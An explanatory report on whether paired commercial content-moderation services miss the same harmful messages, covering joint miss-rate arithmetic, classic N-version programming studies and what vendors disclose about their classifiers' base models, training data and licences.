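# Verifying the Independence of Commercial Content-Safety Services

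## What are hosted content-safety services, and why use two?

A hosted content-safety service is a classifier that a vendor runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. The customer sends text or an image, and the service returns a verdict or a set of scores for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Developers also call it a moderation API; an API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another. Newspapers and social platforms use these services to screen comments. Deployers, the companies that put AI systems into use, also use them to check what users type to a chatbot and what the model writes back.

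Some deployers use two services from different vendors, expecting one to catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on whether the two fail on the same material, and deployers can rarely inspect either service to find out.

### The path of one message

Suppose the deployer of a homework-help chatbot has bought services from two vendors, A and B, and a user asks the chatbot for tips on shoplifting. The deployer's software first sends the request to service A, which returns a score. If the score is above a threshold that the deployer has set, the user sees a refusal and the main model (the large language model that writes the answers) never receives the request. If the score is below the threshold, the request goes to the main model, which may decline or may write the tips. The software then sends the draft answer to service B, compares the result with another threshold, and either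 shows the answer or withholds it. The tips reach the user only if A passes the request, the main model complies and B passes the answer.

Products arrange these checks differently. The documentation for agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, gives an example in *Multi-layered guardrails*. A request there goes through a pattern match for things like credit card numbers, then OpenAI's moderation service, then the deployer's own check. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026), a vendor blog post, describes software that sends the same text to several classifiers at once and rejects the request if any of them blocks it.

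The joint miss rate is the share of harmful items that both services let through, and what counts as an item depends on the layout. In the homework chatbot, A classifies the question and B classifies the answer, so they never see the same text and the item has to be the whole exchange. The rate is easiest to define when both services screen the same text, and anyone with a set of test messages can then compare the services' mistakes one by one.

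A deployer can ask OpenAI for moderation scores together with a generated answer, but if the answer streams to the user's screen as the model writes it, its scores arrive only once the full text is available.

### Scores, severity levels and thresholds

Vendors return their results in different forms. OpenAI's service gives a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, plus one overall flag. Azure AI Content Safety, described in Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at severity 0, 2, 4 or 6. Llama Guard 3, a classifier whose weights Meta has published, outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and any categories violated, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). It is also available as a hosted service through Cloudflare's Guardrails product, which runs on it, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*.

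The deployer's threshold determines whether a result leads to a block. Suppose service A gives the shoplifting request a score of 0.62. A deployer with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it, and a deployer with a threshold of 0.8 lets it pass. Severity levels leave less room for adjustment. Microsoft lets customers filter low, medium and high severity; medium and high; or high alone. The middle setting is the default for text models in its catalogue. In Microsoft's example, a children's game might use a stricter setting than the default, and a game for adults a less strict one.

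Instead of blocking everything above the threshold, a deployer can send it all to a human reviewer, or send only the cases close to the threshold. OpenAI advises customers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions, partly because a polite refusal that discusses a harmful subject can itself be flagged.

At any threshold the deployer sets, a service can miss harmful content by letting it through or raise a false alarm by flagging harmless content. Microsoft's example of a miss is "you are an idiot" scored at severity 0, and its example of a false alarm is "you are a good person" scored at severity 4. The miss rate is the share of harmful items missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items flagged. Moving the threshold generally lowers one rate and raises the other.

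Both rates also depend heavily on the test material. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services during 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hate speech that avoids slurs, Perspective API (a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw) missed 75.4% of the hateful items and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. On Civil Comments, a collection of longer and more explicit comments, it missed 20.9% of the hateful items. Google's Natural Language API missed only 1.8% of the hateful items in Civil Comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. The services have changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to their current performance, but they show why a miss rate reported without a threshold, test set or false-alarm rate is of very little use.

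### How a vendor makes the classifier

A vendor usually starts with a base model, a general model that already handles language, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples paired with the right answer. Before fine-tuning, the vendor has to write a policy that defines each category, collect texts, and give each text a label such as "unsafe: self-harm". The label source is whoever or whatever assigned those labels. Some vendors skip fine-tuning and put the policy in the base model's instructions instead.

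Classifiers with published weights show the process best because their developers tend to describe it. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the base model for Llama Guard 3, and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, as the base for both WildGuard and MD-Judge. Aegis-Guard's developers fine-tuned the original Llama Guard, which was already a safety classifier. A deployer who paired Aegis-Guard with the original Llama Guard would be running a classifier alongside a fine-tuned version of itself. A classifier's lineage consists of its base model, training data, labels, policy definitions and any "teacher" model whose outputs were used to train it.

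Labels can come from people, from another model, or from a mixture. The developers of *GLiGuard* (2026) took safe and unsafe labels from an existing dataset, which they describe as human-annotated, and then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort the unsafe items into fourteen kinds of harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes a more elaborate scheme for finding the exact point at which a long answer turns unsafe:

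1. Cut the answer off at a given token (a word or part of a word) and let language models write many continuations from there.
2. Have an existing guard model rate every completed answer, and look for a high share of unsafe ones. The team settled on 85%, which matched human annotations well in a pilot.
3. Ask another language model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe, since a harmless opening can still lead to harmful continuations.
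4. Mark the token unsafe only if both checks agree.

No person assigns the final label at that level. This is cheap and probably sensible, but if one model labels data for two vendors, both can end up with the same blind spots.

Customers of a hosted service see little of this. They have what Hartmann and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can query the model but cannot inspect its architecture or weights. The table shows roughly what they can see.

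| Stage | What the customer can see |
|---|---|
| Policy | The published category descriptions, though seldom the full instructions to labellers |
| Base model | Its name, if the vendor chooses to give it |
| Training examples | At most a general description |
| Label source | At most a general description |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing |
| Result for a given text | Everything the service returns |
| Threshold | The customer's own setting, where the service offers one |

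Vendors differ in how much more they disclose. OpenAI, for instance, names GPT-4o as the base of its current moderation model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), but describes the labelling in broad terms such as "expert annotation" in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

### Why deployers buy two services

One reason to use two services is that each covers some harms the other doesn't. OpenAI has a category for advice on committing crimes, with "how to shoplift" as its own example; Microsoft's four default harm categories include no equivalent. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists a detector for prompts that try to make the main model break its rules, which has no counterpart among OpenAI's thirteen categories. The services also differ in language coverage. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for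 those four categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, whereas OpenAI reported results from a test in forty. But wider coverage does not provide a second check on every harm. If only one of the services has a category for shoplifting advice, the deployer may in practice have only one service checking for it.

Deployers also want to depend less on a single supplier. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) argues that researchers had come to depend on a tool they did not control, and asks Google to release the model weights and annotation documentation where it has the right to. A supplier can also change a service without closing it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading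 the model behind its service and tells customers that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

A second supplier may also help during an outage, when Microsoft's filter lets requests through unscreened and Cloudflare's blocks them. This report, however, is about harmful content that a service misses while working normally.

The remaining reason, and the one safety arguments rely on, is that a second service may catch harmful messages the first misses. Traefik says, "No single guard catches everything", and recommends several classifiers with different methods. The hope is that if service A misses 5% of harmful messages and service B misses 4%, the two together will miss only 0.2%.

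Out of 10,000 harmful messages, A alone would let 500 through, B alone would let 400 through, and the pair would let 20 through. The last figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, which is valid only if the services fail independently. If A also misses every message that B misses, 400 would still get through, only 100 fewer than with A alone. The second service also adds fees, some delay and possibly more false alarms, since either service can block a harmless message. With false-alarm rates of 3% and 2%, the pair would flag between 3% and 5% of harmless messages.

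A deployer can try to verify that it is near the 20 and not near the 400 by sending test messages, reading what the vendors disclose, and perhaps arranging for an auditor to look at confidential records. It needs to know what each of these methods can establish.

The answer matters most when the deployer has to justify its system to someone else, such as a regulator, a business customer or its own board. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim might be that the homework chatbot will deliver self-harm instructions in fewer than a given number of conversations per million. The argument might be that such instructions reach a student only when the main model produces them and both services miss them. Each step needs evidence, such as measured miss rates on relevant test messages. In a safety case, the credit for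 the second service is the reduction in risk attributed to adding it. A deployer that enters 0.2% as the rate at which both services miss, when the true figure is 4%, has understated this part of the risk by a factor of twenty, even if it measured each service's own miss rate correctly.

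## What does it mean for two services to fail independently?

A deployer that multiplies two services' miss rates of 5% and 4% to get a combined rate of 0.2% is assuming that the services miss harmful messages independently. The multiplication is justified only if they do. The deployer might defend the assumption by saying that the services come from different vendors, or that the vendors built them from different base models, data and labels. In conversation, people tend to conflate these claims with independent failure, but neither one guarantees it.

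### Different vendors, separate lineage, independent failure

A deployer can confirm from its invoices that two services come from different vendors, but it learns little from this about how the services were built. If it paired Cloudflare's Guardrails, which runs on Llama Guard 3, with the same model from another hosting company, it would be buying the same classifier from two suppliers. Other pairs might share only a base model or a source of labels.

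Even if two services have separate lineages and their vendors share nothing, both may still let through a threat in a regional slang that neither vendor had much training text for, or a request for a poison recipe that reads like a chemistry exercise. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, argue that for software in general, one can say very little in advance about how often a specific pair of separately developed programs will fail together. In some pairs, no input defeats both programs, while in others, every input that defeats one also defeats the other.

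Two services, A and B, fail independently on a set of harmful items if, at the thresholds the deployer has set, the share that both miss equals the product of their separate miss rates. Learning that A missed an item then leaves the chance that B missed it unchanged. Because this depends on the items, the same two services can fail independently on one chatbot's traffic but not on another's. Independence describes the services' behaviour, so it doesn't strictly require separate lineage. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one base model could happen to both miss an item exactly as often as chance predicts, though nobody should count on this.

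### From overlap to a joint miss rate

Phi is the usual measure of the overlap. Score each harmful item 1 if service A misses it and 0 if A catches it, do the same for B, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two columns. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. For columns of zeros and ones, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus the product of the two miss rates, and a column with miss rate p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

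joint miss rate = p1·p2 + phi·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

where p1 and p2 are the services' separate miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to stacks of safeguards around language models. It is plain arithmetic and assumes nothing about how the services work. For services that miss 5% and 4%, it gives these results:

| Phi | Messages both services miss, out of 10,000 harmful ones |
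|---|---|
| −0.05 (lowest possible) | 0 |
| 0 (independence) | 20 |
| 0.1 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 234 |
| 0.89 (highest possible) | 400 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 triples the number of messages that get past both services here. The effect is larger for better services. If each missed 0.5%, a phi of 0.1 would raise the joint miss rate to about 21 times the product of their individual miss rates.

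The joint miss rate has limits that hold however dependent the two services are. It is at most the smaller of p1 and p2, which is 4% here, because every item that both services miss is one that the better service missed. It is at least p1 + p2 − 1 when that number is positive, because two sets of misses that add up to more than all the items must overlap. This lower limit is zero for good services but can be positive for weak ones. Perspective API missed 75.4% of ToxiGen's hateful items, so if another service missed 40% of those items, both services would have missed at least 15.4% of them.

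The upper limit also explains why phi cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. A correlation of 1 would need the two columns to match on every item. If A misses 500 messages and B misses 400, at least 100 messages have a 1 in A's column and a 0 in B's. Phi is highest when all of B's misses lie among A's. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, taking p1 as the smaller rate:

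maximum phi = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

This maximum falls quickly as the two miss rates move apart. If one service misses 1% and the other 20%, phi cannot exceed 0.20, and at 0.20 the weaker service catches nothing that the stronger one misses. A deployer that read 0.20 as a weak correlation would be paying for a second service that adds no protection. Yang reports both the raw phi and phi as a fraction of its maximum, which avoids this mistake.

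The identity applies to a fixed set of items that both services see in the same form. A user who rewrites a refused request until it gets through produces new items, which have their own miss rates and phi. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that overlap measured on other inputs doesn't predict how successful such a user will be against the whole system.

### Why separately built services miss the same messages

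Two services built in complete separation can still fail on the same inputs far more often than chance predicts. The explanation comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when designers of flight controls and other critical systems turned to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The designers hoped the versions would rarely fail on the same input, making the system more reliable.

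Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why building programs separately is not enough to make them fail independently. They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for one specification, and defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. They modelled two teams working separately as two independent random draws from this population. For any single input, the failure of one program then has no bearing on the failure of the other, and it is hard to think of a stricter meaning for "built independently". Yet if difficulty varies from input to input, two such programs will, on average, fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

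The same argument applies to content-safety services. Suppose two services screen 10,000 harmful messages, of which 9,000 are blunt and 1,000 are hard to detect, such as sarcasm or coded terms for drugs. Each service misses 1% of the blunt messages and 41% of the hard ones. Within each group, the two services' misses are independent.

| | Blunt messages | Hard messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
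| A misses | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| B misses | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Both miss | 0.9 | 168.1 | 169 |

Each service misses 5% of all messages, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25%, or 25 messages. The pair actually misses 1.69%, nearly seven times as many. Of the 500 messages that A misses, 410 are hard. A miss by A is therefore strong evidence that the message was hard, and it raises the chance that B also misses it from 5% to about 34%. This difficulty effect produces a phi of 0.30 without any contribution from shared lineage.

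Eckhardt and Lee's general result is that the joint failure rate equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. In the example, the square is 0.25% and the variance adds the other 1.44 percentage points. The versions fail independently only when the variance is zero. High difficulty alone doesn't prevent independence. If every message were as hard as the hard ones, each service would miss 41% and both would miss 16.81%, exactly the product of their individual rates. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unreasonable to expect constant difficulty in most applications, and for harmful messages it seems plainly false.

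Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs that the process could produce, but a deployer has one pair, and they note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a version of the formula for a specific pair. If the items are sorted into groups, the joint failure rate is the product of the overall rates, plus a term for how the two failure rates vary together across the groups, plus a term for any overlap that remains inside the groups. The last term is zero in the example above because its groups are perfectly uniform, but any real batch of "coded drug terms" will contain easier and harder messages. Multiplying the miss rates within each group and then averaging will usually give a deployer a more realistic estimate than multiplying the overall rates, but the estimate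 will probably still be too low.

### Hard for one service, easy for the other

Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops that assumption. If the teams must use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative.

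To see the effect, keep the miss rates from the example (41% on hard messages and 1% on the rest) and let each service have its own set of 1,000 hard messages. Each still misses 5% overall. The joint result depends on how far the two sets coincide:

| Share of A's hard messages that are also hard for B | Messages both services miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All | 169 |
| Half | 89 |
| One in ten | 25 |
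| None | 9 |

If one in ten of each service's hard messages is also hard for the other, the two sets overlap as much as two random tenths of the traffic would, and the result is the same as under independence. If the services share no hard messages, the pair does better than independent services would, and phi drops to about −0.03.

A deployer can probably make only limited use of this. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, although they thought it reasonable to believe that two teams always differ somewhat in which inputs they find difficult. If so, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case for separately built pairs. A project manager can at least order one team to use a different programming language or test method, but a deployer buys finished services and can influence the methods only by choosing between products. It can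 look for services that respond to different features of the content. Yang, for instance, found far less overlap between pattern-matching rules and language-model judges than between two language-model judges.

Complete separation may not be the best arrangement. Salako and Strigini consider developers who share something useful, such as a correction to the specification. Each version becomes less likely to fail, but if one fails, the other may be more likely to fail with it. Two vendors that train on the same good public collection of self-harm messages would be in a similar position. If the collection cut each service's miss rate from 5% to 1% while raising phi from 0 to 0.1, the joint miss rate would fall from 0.25% to 0.11%.

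### The Knight and Leveson experiment

This theory does not give the size of the overlap in real programs. In the best-known attempt to measure it, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other eighteen. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults.

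They then ran every version on the same one million random inputs and compared each version's 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Given the individual failure rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level was 2.33.

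Their published counts also allow a calculation closer to the deployer's problem. On average, a single version failed on about 702 inputs per million. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both versions failed on about 13 inputs per million, compared with roughly 0.36 if their failures had been independent. Adding a second version therefore removed about 98% of the failures, but left about 36 times as many as independence would predict.

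Versions that contain the same mistake can fail on mostly different inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. In another fault, programmers handling three points on a straight line allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. Counting only those failures, phi would be about 0.40, even though the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

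Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students published objections to the result. They argued that a class project with no prescribed development method did not count as proper N-version programming, that the acceptance testing was too limited, and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited a later UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

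Knight and Leveson responded to these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs failed on far fewer inputs than those in the earlier UCLA experiment that reported failure rates (0.07% on average, against 27%). They argued that the six-language study counted identical faults but didn't test whether failures coincided, and that seemingly unrelated faults can cause failures on the same input. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. Most tellingly, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected independence.

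Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Whether or not the objection holds for flight software, it does not apply to two content-safety services, because when both miss a message, they make the same error by passing it.

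The reply is convincing on the statistical question, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame the original finding on one careless class. But the evidence came from university projects and small programs, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend beyond the program they had tested. The evidence shows that separate development does not prove independence, but it gives no estimate of phi for two moderation services. More recently, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) returns to the question for software written by language models and applies its method to 224 programming problems and twelve models.

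### What a correlated second service is worth

Littlewood and colleagues note that majority-vote systems built from three of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless, and their data would not have supported that conclusion. However, some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular combination will improve reliability.

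Alotaibi and Ahmed express the gain from adding content-safety service B to service A as A's miss rate multiplied by the share of A's misses that B catches. In the example with blunt and hard messages, A misses 500 messages and B catches 331 of them. If the two services failed independently, B would catch 475. The correlation reduces B's catches by 144, which is a serious loss, but B still catches about two thirds of what A misses. The gain disappears only if B misses everything that A misses.

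A deployer that insists on independence can also end up with a pair of services that misses more. Suppose it already uses A, which misses 5% of harmful messages, and must choose between two partners. One also misses 5%, and its misses correlate with A's at a phi of 0.30, so about 1.7% of harmful messages get past both services. The other is independent of A but misses 40%, so 2% get past both. If the only aim is to let fewer harmful messages through, the correlated service is the better purchase.

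The deployer needs a joint miss rate low enough for its purpose. If its safety case allows 2%, a pair of services with a joint rate of 1.7% is good enough, however strongly their misses correlate. Full independence is a much stronger condition, and the deployer needs it only to calculate the joint rate from the two separate rates. It doesn't need independence if it can measure the joint rate directly or find a trustworthy upper bound on it.

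## What do vendors disclose about how their services are built?

The easiest evidence for a deployer to get about two services is what their vendors have already published. These documents can show that both services contain the same model, and for one group of suppliers they do, but they can't show how often both services miss the same message.

### Three suppliers, one model family

Databricks and Snowflake, which sell platforms for storing data and running AI models, and Cloudflare, which runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites, have all offered safety filters for language models. Databricks' *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* names Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the filter in the company's older gateway. Cloudflare's Guardrails uses Llama Guard 3 8B, which Cloudflare still named in documentation updated on August 27, 2026. When Snowflake (2024) released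 its filter, Cortex Guard, in July 2024, it named Llama Guard 2 as the underlying model, but by May 2026 Snowflake's *AI_COMPLETE (Single string)* listed Llama Guard 3 instead. Snowflake's online overview of AI functions did not mention Cortex Guard in November 2026, so new customers should ask about its current status.

A deployer that bought all three filters would get only two versions of the same Meta product. Cloudflare's and Snowflake's filters may be the same model, although Snowflake doesn't give the size of its Llama Guard 3 and Meta has released more than one size. If so, they would let through nearly the same messages, and their joint miss rate would be close to that of either one alone. Small differences could still come from how each company uses the model. Cloudflare splits long texts into chunks and checks each one separately, while Snowflake's Cortex Guard checks only the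 main model's answers.

Meta made both Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. The two models may well miss different messages, but Meta has reused training data within the series. It trained Llama Guard 3 partly on English examples it had used for the original Llama Guard, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a copy of Meta's model card (the fact sheet that developers publish with a model).

The overlap can change without the customer doing anything. Cortex Guard began on the model that Databricks' older gateway still uses and later moved to the version of the series that Cloudflare uses. Cloudflare tells customers that it may update the model behind Guardrails. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao announced plans to add other models.

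Databricks' newer gateway instead checks for unsafe content with a written policy and a general language model, called the evaluator, that judges whether a text breaks the policy (*Service policies for AI securables*). Databricks preselects an evaluator, but the customer can choose another. Lortz's *How to safeguard AI workloads with Unity Gateway Guardrails* gives databricks-gpt-5-nano, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano running on Databricks, as an example of the default. A deployer that moved to this gateway would no longer have the overlap with Cloudflare. But if it used this evaluator and its other service was OpenAI's moderation API, both classifiers would be built on OpenAI models.

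A deployer can also buy one vendor's classifier twice. Microsoft applies Azure AI Content Safety filters by default to models that customers deploy from its catalogue through its serverless option. A deployer that adds Azure AI Content Safety to such a model as a separate check may be running the same classifiers on the same text twice.

### Why this overlap is visible

Llama Guard's weights are public, but outsiders can trace it through other companies' products mainly because of its licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company that offers a product or service containing Llama to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. The Llama 3.1 licence, which covers Llama Guard 3 8B, has the same requirement. The Llama 3 licence required the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", as *Llama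 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows, and Databricks' page for its older gateway still uses nearly that wording.

The licence also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. If a company makes such a model available, the model's name must begin with "Llama". This rule could expose a link between two services even if neither contains Llama itself.

These notices also reveal less obvious overlaps. NVIDIA offers a content-safety classifier with its own list of harms. The classifier's documentation carries the notice and names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. Meta made that model by further training Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of Llama Guard 3, to follow instructions. A deployer that paired NVIDIA's classifier with Cloudflare's Guardrails would therefore have two classifiers with different fine-tuning but closely related base models.

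NVIDIA fine-tuned its newer classifier, released in October 2025, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The settings on the model's page at Hugging Face (2025), a site where developers publish models, and the published dimensions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B imply that NVIDIA trained about 3.4 million weights, equal to roughly 0.04% of the base model's eight billion. Almost all of the classifier's ability to interpret language, including regional slang and coded terms, therefore came from Meta. The percentage is not an estimate of shared misses, however, because a small addition can change a classifier's verdicts a great deal.

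The notice may show that a product uses a Llama model without showing which part uses it. CrowdStrike, a security company, reproduces a Llama licence in the documentation for its AI security product, but customers can't tell from the licence text alone whether the content filter uses Llama. Companies can also overlook the duty to include the notice, or put it on a page that customers seldom read.

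Many other open models have looser terms than Llama's. The Qwen team released Qwen3Guard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires notices only from companies that pass on copies of the model. A vendor that keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the verdicts doesn't pass on copies, so two vendors could both run Qwen3Guard without telling anyone. Public evidence may therefore overstate how common Llama is among these services relative to other open models.

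Disclosure can vary between one company's products, as it does at Snowflake. Snowflake (2026) introduced another guardrail, this one against prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions), and described its model only as a "specialized LLM". The customer documentation, *Cortex AI Guardrails*, doesn't name the model either.

### What the main proprietary services disclose

No outside licence obliges vendors that develop their own classifiers to name a base model. OpenAI named GPT-4o as the base model in the 2024 launch post for its classifier, but left it out of the information sheet it issued in June 2026. The sheet lists broad sources of training data: the public internet, partner companies, users, and OpenAI's own trainers and researchers. It refers readers to the launch post and an August 2022 technical paper for details of data generation and annotation, though the paper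 was published two years before the model came out.

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* describes the service as an "ensemble of classification models" but doesn't name the models. That document and Microsoft's transparency note for the service date from 2024, so Microsoft may have published more since. Amazon advertises that its equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, "blocks up to 88% of harmful content", but the product page, *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, gives no test set, threshold or base model.

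| Service | Base model | Training data | Label source | Languages | Version notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | GPT-4o | Public, partner, user and synthetic data; no list of datasets | "Expert annotation" | Tested in 40 | Continuous upgrades planned |
| Azure AI Content Safety (2024 documents) | Not stated | Not stated, apart from samples that customers volunteer | Not stated | 8 | Not stated |
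| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (product page; languages from AWS's 2025 announcement) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | More than 60 in the Standard tier | Not stated |
| Google's Perspective API | Models of the BERT type, distilled into smaller ones | Online comments, including from Wikipedia and *The New York Times* | Crowd workers, 3 to 10 per comment | 18 | Closes December 31, 2026 |
| Mistral moderation (2024 release) | Ministral 8B | Not stated | Not stated | 11 | Dated model name |

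Of the five services, Perspective is the one whose vendor said the most about where its training texts and labels came from. It is still running in early December 2026. Google Cloud also sells Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers. Its 2025 documentation listed the filters and the languages Google had tested, but did not name the model behind the filters.

A deployer that took the table at face value might pair OpenAI with Mistral, because those vendors name different base models. It couldn't make that comparison for a pair such as Azure and Bedrock, but "not stated" is not evidence of overlap. Vendors have ordinary commercial reasons for withholding these details, and some may also worry that attackers would use them to find messages that get through.

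The prompt-based checks in Databricks' newer gateway are somewhat more open. Customers can read the exact policy that the evaluator applies and know which evaluator they have selected, but they can't see how its developer trained it.

### What fuller disclosure could settle

If both vendors in a pair agreed to disclose more, one confirmed match in any part of the lineage would be enough to disprove that the two services have separate lineages. To establish separation, the deployer would need complete lineage lists from both vendors, because a confirmed difference rules out overlap only in that part.

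OpenAI and Mistral disclose that their services are built on different models, GPT-4o and Ministral 8B. This rules out the possibility that both services run on the same model, but little else. The developers may still have trained the two models on many of the same web pages, and the vendors could have fine-tuned their classifiers on the same public collection of hate speech or hired the same labelling firm.

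The most useful single disclosure is probably the name and version of the base model. "Llama" alone could mean the same weights that another service uses or a model two generations older. The base model also matters when a vendor writes only a prompt. In Lortz's demonstration, a custom rule against mentioning competitors worked with GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluator, but not reliably with GPT-5 nano or GPT-5 mini. The demonstration used only a handful of prompts, but it shows why two vendors with the same policy may get different verdicts.

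If vendors listed their training datasets, a deployer could check whether both services share training material and whether either was trained on the collection it plans to use as a test, which would make that service look better than it is. Without such lists, it is easy to guess wrongly. For example, OpenAI reports testing its moderation model on comments from a Jigsaw dataset. This doesn't show that the model shares training data with Jigsaw's Perspective, because the comments were used for testing and OpenAI doesn't identify the public data it trained on.

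Customers can create an overlap of this kind themselves. Microsoft does not train its models on the texts that customers send for screening, but it invites customers to volunteer examples, which it may use for improvements. A deployer that sends the same missed messages to both its vendors gives them shared training data. This may well be worth doing, since both services should get better at catching such messages, but the deployer should keep a record of it.

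If vendors disclosed their teacher models, deployers could see whether one model's judgements had shaped two services. Vendors sometimes mention a teacher without naming it. For Llama Guard 3, Meta used one language model to write safe and unsafe prompts about attacks on code interpreters and another, without safety training, to write the answers, but named neither. If a second vendor disclosed that it had used Llama 3 to write similar examples, a deployer still couldn't tell whether the two services shared a teacher.

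The name of a labelling contractor is weaker evidence. One firm can assign different people to two clients and give them different instructions, so a shared contractor doesn't prove that the labels have the same errors. The instructions would be more informative. Meta aligned Llama Guard 3 with a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. If two vendors both wrote their policies from that list, both services could miss a harm that the list leaves out, even if they used different base models and labellers.

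### Subprocessor lists and bills of materials

A vendor's list of subprocessors, the firms it brings in to handle its customers' personal data, could help show whether its service relies on another company's model. EU data-protection law requires a vendor acting as a processor to get its customers' authorisation before using a subprocessor, and many vendors publish a list to meet this requirement. If a moderation vendor forwards each message to OpenAI for a verdict, OpenAI should appear on the list. A deployer that already uses OpenAI's moderation service would then know to ask which model the vendor calls.

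The list won't reveal a model that the vendor runs itself. A company that runs Llama Guard on its own servers sends no customer data to Meta, so it has no reason to list Meta. AWS likewise promises never to share Bedrock customers' data with the providers of the models they use. Labelling firms that work only on public or synthetic texts can be missing for the same reason. Conversely, two vendors that both list Amazon may only be renting its computers.

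A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies use these lists to quickly find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered security flaw. The two main formats have added fields for AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has supported machine-learning models since 2023 and can record what a component was derived from. SPDX 3.0, published by the Linux Foundation in 2024, can record which dataset a developer used to train a model.

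If both vendors supplied complete files, the deployer's software could search them for matching models and ancestors. Each file can identify a model by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model would have different hashes, so the search would find the match only if both vendors had filled in the ancestor field. That field is optional, as are most of the other relevant fields. Customers of a hosted service don't normally receive such a file because they never receive the software.

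### When the vendor does not know

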